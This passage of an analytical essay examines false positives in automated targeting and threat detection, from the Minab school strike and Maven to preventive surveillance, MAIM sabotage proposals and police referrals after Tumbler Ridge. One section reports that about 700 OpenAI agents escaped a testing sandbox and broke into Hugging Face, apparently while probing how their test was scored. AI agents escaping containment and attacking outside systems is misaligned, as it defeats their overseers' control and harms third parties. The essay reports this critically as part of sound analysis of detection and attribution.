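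Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame. His sources, who included former military officials, said the compound would have been on a target list that American staff had compiled over decades and military lawyers had reviewed. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. A week earlier, officials had also told the New York Times that human error was to blame rather than new technology. But the inquiry was at an early stage, and The New York Times (2026) reported that people briefed on it did not yet know who had failed to verify the data.

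Six months later, Bloomberg's sources, including officials who had worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation, agreed that the intelligence was out of date. They added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent information. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them.

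These accounts are mostly compatible. Albergotti explains where the false record came from, and Bloomberg explains why nobody caught it. Palantir's answer concerns who had the duty to catch it, and would be true even if every officer had assumed that Maven was checking. Bloomberg's sources had worked on the inquiry, so they were probably better informed, but they too were anonymous, and military officials have an interest in sharing the blame with a supplier. Albergotti's point that a suitable AI tool could have found the school is consistent with the claim that people wrongly thought they already had one.

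The CNN report is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. If the targeting platform was warning staff about old intelligence, they overrode a correct alarm rather than taking the absence of a warning as approval, which would be close to the opposite of automation bias. Both reports could be accurate if the warnings appeared in a program other than Maven, or if one group dismissed them and a group later in the process saw the target without them.

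If Bloomberg's report is right, this was an omission error like those in the cockpit experiments, except that at Minab the lack of a warning from the machine would have left a false positive in place.

### New errors and inherited ones

In the Tornado case, a computer mislabeled a friendly aircraft from fresh radar data, and no person had suggested the label. At Minab, software carried an old human error into a strike plan faster than staff could have done by hand. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school independently. Lavender is closer to the Tornado case because the program itself drew new conclusions about people, though old intelligence about known militants determined what it looked for.

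Without automatic classification, the crew would not have had a label identifying the Tornado as a missile. The Minab site, however, was already on record as a military target, and planners without automated tools might have bombed it too. They would have had more time to notice the playground, but it is impossible to know whether anyone would have. In Kabul in 2021, people watched a harmless target for most of a day and still attacked it.

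The two errors need different remedies. Better classification criteria, a working transponder or an independent sensor could have saved the Tornado. None of these would have prevented the strike on the school. That would have required linking the 2019 note to the main database, or a rule that entries expire unless someone confirms them. Reading the existing database more accurately would have led to the same strike.

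Testing can also miss an inherited error. If engineers measure targeting software by how often its recommendations match the military's list, Minab counts as a success, since the list named it as a naval facility. The error appears only when someone checks the list against what is actually at the site. The Pentagon does this too rarely, according to Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser whose findings on civilian casualties mostly disappeared from an official study. He told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by false assumptions, and that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards.

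Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's optimism about what software could do, but the function's value also depends on how many false alarms it raises.

Suppose it catches nearly every stale record but also questions 5% of genuine military sites. On a day with 1,000 targets, it would raise about 50 needless queries. If each takes an hour to resolve, ten specialists could finish in five hours, while one would need 50. An understaffed office may then start to dismiss the queries, as officials reportedly dismissed the alerts before Minab.

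### More targets and less time for each

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. With Maven, staff took several minutes to do work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. By the White House's figures, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

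Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Project Maven, said last year that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars. He also said that a team of 20 using the software had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 people that chose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to confirm 1,000 decisions an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is longer than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender but too short to find an old satellite image and compare it with a new one.

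Speed can add errors because more strikes mean more mistakes, even if the share of bad records stays the same, and because shorter reviews catch fewer bad records. Suppose one target record in 500 is wrong in the way that Minab's was. A list of 13,000 targets would contain 26 such records. If reviewers catch 90% of them, about three lead to strikes on the wrong place. If haste lowers the catch rate to 50%, 13 lead to such strikes. A slower campaign of 1,000 targets with a 90% catch rate would probably have no such strikes.

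Supporters of fast targeting argue that it saves lives by disabling an enemy before it can respond. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious reason for haste against a missile launcher that is about to move or fire, but a weaker one against a building that has stood in the same place for years. Planners had known about the Minab compound long before the war. They could have checked fixed targets in advance and kept the faster process for mobile ones. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

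Target quality may also fall as a campaign continues. O'Connor cites a report that Cooper told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Once the well-established targets are gone, the software has to choose from sites with a smaller share of real targets. This lower base rate reduces the positive predictive value of each recommendation, even if the software is as accurate as before. No published figures show whether this happened in Iran.

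### What the public record can measure

The few public accuracy figures for Maven concern its original task, recognising objects in images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Airwars also mentions a fall below 30%, but attributes it to desert terrain and names no source. The software has probably changed a good deal since 2024.

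Even if these figures were reliable, they would not show how often an alert is false, because that also depends on how rare tanks are and how often the software mistakes a lorry for one. The figures also do not bear directly on Minab, where the military already had a location and did not need software to find it.

Nobody can calculate an error rate for strikes that used AI, or compare it with the rate for other strikes, without a record of which strikes used it. In February 2024 American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that computer vision had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said that there was no sign of its use in the strike that killed him, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether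 that strike was among those the official had described.

The Pentagon's report on Minab could answer some of the open questions, including whether Maven showed any warning and whether anyone saw it. Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. According to Hindustan Times, the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding.

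After the Kabul strike, the Defense Department admitted its mistake and gave details in less than a month. In October 2026 advisers to Hegseth were planning to withhold the Minab report until after the 3 November congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The article also describes bills in both houses to force the report's release. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

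## Automated flagging of suspected rogue actors

Patriot, Lavender and Maven served governments that were already at war. Some writers on catastrophic risk have considered using automated surveillance earlier, to find rogue actors before they attack. A rogue actor is a person, group or AI system that someone believes to be preparing serious harm outside any authority's control. One well-known proposal involves watching whole populations for individuals who want to destroy a city. Another involves sabotaging rival states' AI projects before they produce a system that could dominate the world or escape control. Under either proposal, people would often have to act on suspicion alone.

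### Preventive policing

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what societies would have to do if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. In his "easy nukes" example, anyone could build a nuclear bomb from materials such as glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon and could not be deterred. He argues that even one in a million would be too many for civilisation to survive.

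Bostrom's answer is preventive policing, which means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. The tag carries cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If the software detects something suspicious, an officer reviews the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Officers make arrests only in the small fraction of cases where the wearer ignores repeated warnings. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

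He also suggests that, without such a system, frightened governments might imprison anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", had a greater than 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

Bostrom does not recommend any of this outright. He says almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers well known, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. But he argues that governments could not safely wait for the danger to appear, because building the system would take years and they might have only days or hours of warning.

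His 1% threshold fits the first section's formula if missing an attack is 99 times as bad as imprisoning an innocent person. For an attack that destroys a city, that ratio is, if anything, too low. Reaching 1% is the harder problem. If one person in a million is a plotter, the indicators would have to be about ten thousand times as common among plotters as among everyone else, and few real indicators are. Indicators a hundred times as common among plotters would raise the probability only to 0.01%, and a government that acted on them would imprison about ten thousand innocent people for each plotter.

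In *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, the danger is smaller than Bostrom fears, and each flag is more likely to be a false positive.

### Sabotage of rival AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) applied similar reasoning to states in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They describe a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to a rival's aggressive bid for sole AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

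The argument is partly a forecast. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, presents it as a claim about what frightened great powers will do to one another's data centres and power supplies. Others had already recommended force. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI notes that such schemes assume outsiders can monitor AI progress and interrupt it in time.

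Jason Ross Arnold disputed that assumption in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips, computing power and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may matter as much and are much harder to see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that cost far less than its American rivals. Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to follow, or happen at many scattered laboratories. Spying could also provoke a conflict, since agents who monitor a project can steal from it too.

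In Arnold's example of a false positive, American officials discover that China is stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead, and begin sabotage. China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. He also describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, and so prefers to attack first.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also notes that the security of AI projects must fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the technology but weak enough for rival governments to observe and damage the projects. Visibility is probably high now because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change.

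Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but blamed the race for superintelligence itself. They argued that states would spy on and sabotage one another even without MAIM, and with less warning. MAIM would add graduated, milder responses, talks about red lines, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Their main red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Another critic, David Abecassis, had argued that this stage could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years.

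This is a good reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that governments have good enough intelligence to sabotage the right projects. One part of the reply could make false positives more likely. If a state strengthens its defences and refuses transparency and negotiations as pressure rises, according to the reply, competing states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

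A state with an ordinary AI industry also has reasons to protect it from saboteurs, especially after the first sabotage. Suppose a state racing for dominance would take such precautions 90% of the time, and a state that is only afraid would take them 60% of the time. Seeing the precautions then multiplies the odds that the state is racing by only 1.5. If the probability was 20% before, it rises to 27%, which is far from confirmation. Iraq's denials before the 2003 invasion were similarly treated as evidence of guilt.

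Other proposals aim to reduce the need to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the US AI industry resilient, drawing on the Cold War measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In the first section's terms, resilience lowers the loss from a missed threat (L). If that loss falls from 99 times the loss from a mistaken strike to nine times, the threshold for striking rises from 1% to 10%, and a government can safely leave many more weak suspicions alone.

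### A million people and two checks

A simple model shows how accurate either kind of monitoring would have to be. Suppose an agency monitors a million people, ten of whom are dangerous. Its software detects 95% of the dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Most real systems are much less accurate.

On average, the software flags 9.5 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct because so few of the people it screens are dangerous. Couriers were similarly rare among the people screened in the search for them in Pakistan.

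The agency can improve its accuracy by running a second check on everyone the software flags. If the second check also detects 95% of dangerous people, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about nine dangerous people and ten harmless ones remain. So about 47% of the people both checks flag are dangerous.

But the two checks may share data. If both rely on the same phone records, a journalist who calls militants will look suspicious in both. The first check's flag may also influence the second check. The table gives the results when the second check still catches 95% of dangerous people but repeats more of the first one's mistakes.

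| Second check | Dangerous people still flagged | Harmless people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Passes 1% of false flags (independent) | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Passes 10% of false flags | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Passes 50% of false flags | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |

An agency that wrongly assumes the two checks make independent errors will think a person flagged by both is about 50% likely to be a rogue actor, when the true probability could be below 2%. If its threshold for action is 10%, it would act against all 509 people still flagged, when it should act against none of them without more evidence.

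The agency could notice this mistake from the length of its list. If the two checks were independent, about 19 people would remain, so a list of 509 means either that the checks share errors or that there are far more dangerous people than anyone thought. Someone who does not expect the software to be wrong may choose the second explanation.

Extra checks also let more real threats escape. One check misses one dangerous person in twenty, and two miss about one in ten. Adding a third independent check of the same quality would make 99% of the remaining flags correct, but the three together would miss about one dangerous person in seven. If each missed person could destroy a city, the agency may prefer to investigate 1,000 harmless people.

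The base rate is also a guess. If one person per million were dangerous instead of ten, only 8% of the flags that passed two independent checks would be correct. A real agency would probably not know which rate applied, since the two populations would look almost the same until somebody attacked.

### Many defenders

The model has one agency, but several governments and companies might be watching the same suspect, each able to act alone. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 1% chance of mistakenly striking a harmless target. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken strike is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If each has that 1% chance every year, the chance over ten years is about 87%.

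In a 2016 paper with Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can do something alone, the decision tends to fall to whoever errs most in its favour. MAIM has this structure, because a project is in danger whenever any capable rival sees it as a threat. Few states could carry out such an attack today. With three, the figure would be 3%, and it would rise if cheaper cyberattacks allowed more governments or private groups to join in.

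Shared errors make a second check less useful, but here they lower the chance that at least one defender strikes by mistake. If all twenty defenders use the same software and data, they make the same mistakes, and that chance is only 1%. But all twenty would then be wrong at once, and no ally would be left to object.

If defenders' errors are independent, requiring two to agree before anyone strikes lowers the chance of a mistaken strike from 18% to 1.7%. The rule has little effect on the response to a real threat if each defender has a 50% chance of recognising it, because at least two almost certainly will. If each has only a 10% chance, the rule lowers the chance that someone acts from 88% to 61%. It could also prevent a justified response when one government has a unique source that it cannot share.

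A defender can apply a weaker version of the rule on its own by treating the others' restraint as evidence. If nineteen competent observers have studied the same project and none thinks it dangerous, the twentieth should doubt its own reading. This works only if the others really examined the project and were not waiting for someone else to act.

### How suspicion feeds on itself

A flag changes what the agency does next, and the results can seem to confirm the flag. The calculations so far omit this effect because they treat a flag as a single event.

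A flag can make a harmless person look more suspicious because the agency then collects more data on them. Suppose 2% of a harmless person's recorded acts look suspicious, compared with 3% of a plotter's. If an agency records 20 acts by a harmless person, it will find 0.4 suspicious acts on average. If it flags that person and records 500 acts, it will find ten on average. By raw count, the person now seems 25 times as suspicious as their neighbours, only because the agency has recorded 25 times as many acts. But ten in 500 is the expected rate for a harmless person, and by Bayes' rule it should cut the odds that the person is a plotter by more than half.

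The file may still look like a strong case, because a list of ten suspicious acts rarely includes the other 490 acts observed. The eight hours of surveillance in Kabul in 2021 produced such a list. The agency could get a fair comparison by watching a few randomly chosen people just as closely, but this would intrude on people whom nobody suspects.

Repeated screening can also make harmless people look more suspicious. If software wrongly flags 1,000 people a month and its mistakes depend on stable traits, such as a journalist's contacts, it will flag the same people every month. After a year each has twelve flags, which an analyst may read as twelve separate reasons for suspicion. If the mistakes were random, about 12,000 people would receive at least one flag in the year, but very few would receive more than two.

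Training the software on its own flags can also make it less accurate. Known plotters are rare, so engineers may add people the system has already flagged to the training examples. In the model, about 99% of those people are harmless. A new version trained on them would learn to find people who resemble those the old version wrongly flagged, and it would still score well if tested against the same list. To prevent this, the agency could thoroughly investigate a random sample of flags before using any as examples. Among 200 flags, it would find about two real threats if 1% of flags were correct and about 94 if 47% were, so even a small sample would reveal the difference.

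A missed attack adds pressure to flag more people. If the agency responds by raising its software's detection rate from 95% to 99% and accepting a higher false-positive rate of 1%, it finds on average 0.4 more of the ten dangerous people and flags 9,000 more harmless ones.

### Framing someone else

An adversary who knows what a system looks for can deliberately create false positives. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces imitating the code of North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

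Adding checks, the usual remedy for false positives, does not clear people who have been framed. Suppose an adversary plants evidence against ten harmless people in the model, and does it so well that they look like real plotters to every check. After two independent checks, about nine real plotters, nine framed people and ten accidental false positives remain, so 32% of flags are correct, compared with 47% without the framing. A third check removes nearly all the accidental errors but leaves real and framed suspects in about equal numbers. Better sensors cannot raise the share of correct flags above half, because they correctly report the planted evidence.

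Separate organisations can agree because they rely on the same evidence. Twenty defenders who find the same planted code have only one piece of evidence, chosen by whoever planted it. The best protection is evidence that is hard for an adversary to fake, such as physical access, payment records over several years, or an informant whose position others can verify.

If states race to build AI, a weaker country that fears both leading powers might gain if one sabotaged the other, which would give it a motive to set them against each other. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can prove who carried it out. That may be true before an attack, but afterwards the victim has to decide whom to punish, and without attribution it would have to guess.

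### The attack on Hugging Face

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its AI agents had probably carried it out. SC Media UK reported the finding in *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. It is unclear whether Hugging Face suspected anyone in the meantime, and if so, whom.

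The attack was real, so the alarm was not a false positive, but there was a danger of blaming the wrong party. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An investigator who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders would naturally have suspected a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

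An automated system that chose among known hostile groups could not have reached the right answer, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the listed explanations and leaves any other at zero whatever the evidence. If the list had contained two criminal groups and one state, the system would have assigned all the probability to those three and might have been very confident in one. Such a system needs a "none of these" category and should send a case to people when the probability of that category rises.

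METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test they were taking was scored. A defender who interpreted the intrusion as preparation for war would have been right about the event and the attackers' capability, but wrong about their purpose.

If Hugging Face or a government had struck back automatically within hours, it would have chosen its target by where the traffic seemed to come from. Waiting nine days from the start of the attack gave OpenAI time to find the source in its own records. The delay would have been dangerous if the agents had kept attacking, but a defender can block intruders quickly without knowing who they are and take longer to decide whom to punish.

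### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

AI companies already decide whether to report suspicious users. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that an automated system had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police.

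OpenAI decided against alerting Canadian police about the suspect. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm and had found no credible or imminent planning. It closed the account. The software had therefore raised a correct alarm, but the threshold that people applied kept it from reaching the police.

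Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* describes a letter that OpenAI sent to Canadian ministers about two weeks after the shooting. OpenAI wrote that it had loosened its referral rule "several months ago". If so, the change came after the June ban but before the attack, so the shooting did not cause it. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date of the change.

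Under the looser rule, staff can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. The letter said that the company would now refer the account it closed in June. The company also made new promises, including periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, direct contacts with Canadian police, and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI had found the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* adds that mental health and behavioural professionals help review difficult cases, and that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had not yet seen a detailed plan.

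Politicians pushed in the same direction. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked for a national reporting threshold because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". In September the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (iNFOnews.ca, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described new media allegations that the chatbot had also advised the attacker on weapon accessories.

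OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today shows only that the new rule catches a case whose outcome is already known. A rule that referred every user to the police would catch it too. Target, means and timing are also the details that best separate a plan from a violent story, so no longer requiring them is likely to add many harmless people to those referred.

Suppose staff see 10,000 alarming accounts a year, five of which belong to future attackers. A strict rule refers 100 accounts to the police, including two that belong to future attackers. A looser rule refers 2,000, including four. The looser rule finds two more attackers but also refers nearly 1,900 more harmless people, and only one in 500 of its referrals is a future attacker.

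That could still be worthwhile. If the police respond with a conversation, each mistake does little harm compared with a school shooting, though a visit by armed officers to a frightened teenager can go badly. The benefit is also uncertain, because police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and nobody can know whether a referral would have changed what they did. OpenAI promised more transparency about its reports to the police. Figures on how many of those reports concerned harmless people would help show whether the looser rule works.

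### What automation could do better

There is a serious case that automation would make such errors less common. Machines can check flags quickly, so an agency could review every flag several times, which no human office would have time to do. The twenty seconds that reviewers reportedly spent on each Lavender target reflect a shortage of people as well as a policy. If the reviews are independent, a second review that wrongly confirms 1 percent of false flags would reduce 1,000 of them to ten.

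Making several AI models' judgments independent is difficult, because companies train many models on much the same text and a government may give them all the same intelligence. Using models from different companies would probably help, but giving each model different evidence would help more. One system might receive only financial records and another only satellite images, with neither given the other's result. An agency could also have one system look for evidence that a suspect is harmless and argue that case, which few analysts get credit for doing.

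Crowds could provide another check. In a footnote to the Panopticon, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious feed, without names, to 100 random citizens, and forwarding it to the authorities only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. Suppose each viewer has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless scene. The chance that ten or more flag it is about 3%, so the crowd clears nearly all such cases. But if the scene is misleading enough to fool 20% of viewers, ten or more will almost certainly flag it, and it will go to the authorities. A higher quota would clear that scene too, but it would also clear some plotters who behave discreetly.

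Software can also store each piece of evidence behind a judgment, with its source and date, and mark every later conclusion that depends on it. People seldom keep such a record, which would have exposed the circular reasoning about al-Shifa. It is easier to trust than the reasons a language model writes for an answer, because an outsider can check the record, while the written reasons may not be what produced the answer.

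Programs are also easier to test than analysts. Engineers can run the same case through a program many times, removing one report or changing one name each time. They can also measure its errors directly. If a program wrongly flags none of 3,000 harmless test cases, its false-positive rate on such cases is probably below 0.1%. No team of analysts could judge 3,000 planted cases without getting tired or guessing that they were being tested. The measured rate applies only to cases like those in the test, and an adversary will look for cases that differ from them.

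Automation could reduce the harm from errors as well as their number by making mild responses available early. Bostrom notes that a government could bar weakly suspected people from the equipment and materials for an attack instead of imprisoning them. In the model, a one-day suspension of access for everyone the first check flags would deprive harmless people of about 1,000 days of access in total, and a day may be enough for a second check. Imprisoning the same people for a year would take 365 times as much of their time and do them far more harm in other ways.

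A suspension can prevent an attack only if the attack depends on what the defender suspends. The Tumbler Ridge attacker lost one ChatGPT account and opened another, but needed neither to use a gun. OpenAI's agents, however, could do nothing without computers to run on. A laboratory that sells custom DNA can also prevent an attack by suspending an order, because a customer who needs a dangerous sequence cannot easily make it at home.

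Reversible responses also help reveal mistakes, because an innocent person who loses access to a service can complain and an investigator can examine the account, provided the agency reads the complaints. The share of successful appeals would be only a rough guide to the false-positive rate, since guilty people also complain and some innocent people give up. If officials regard suspension as harmless, they will lower the threshold until large numbers of people lose access on almost no evidence, with nobody assigned to restore it.
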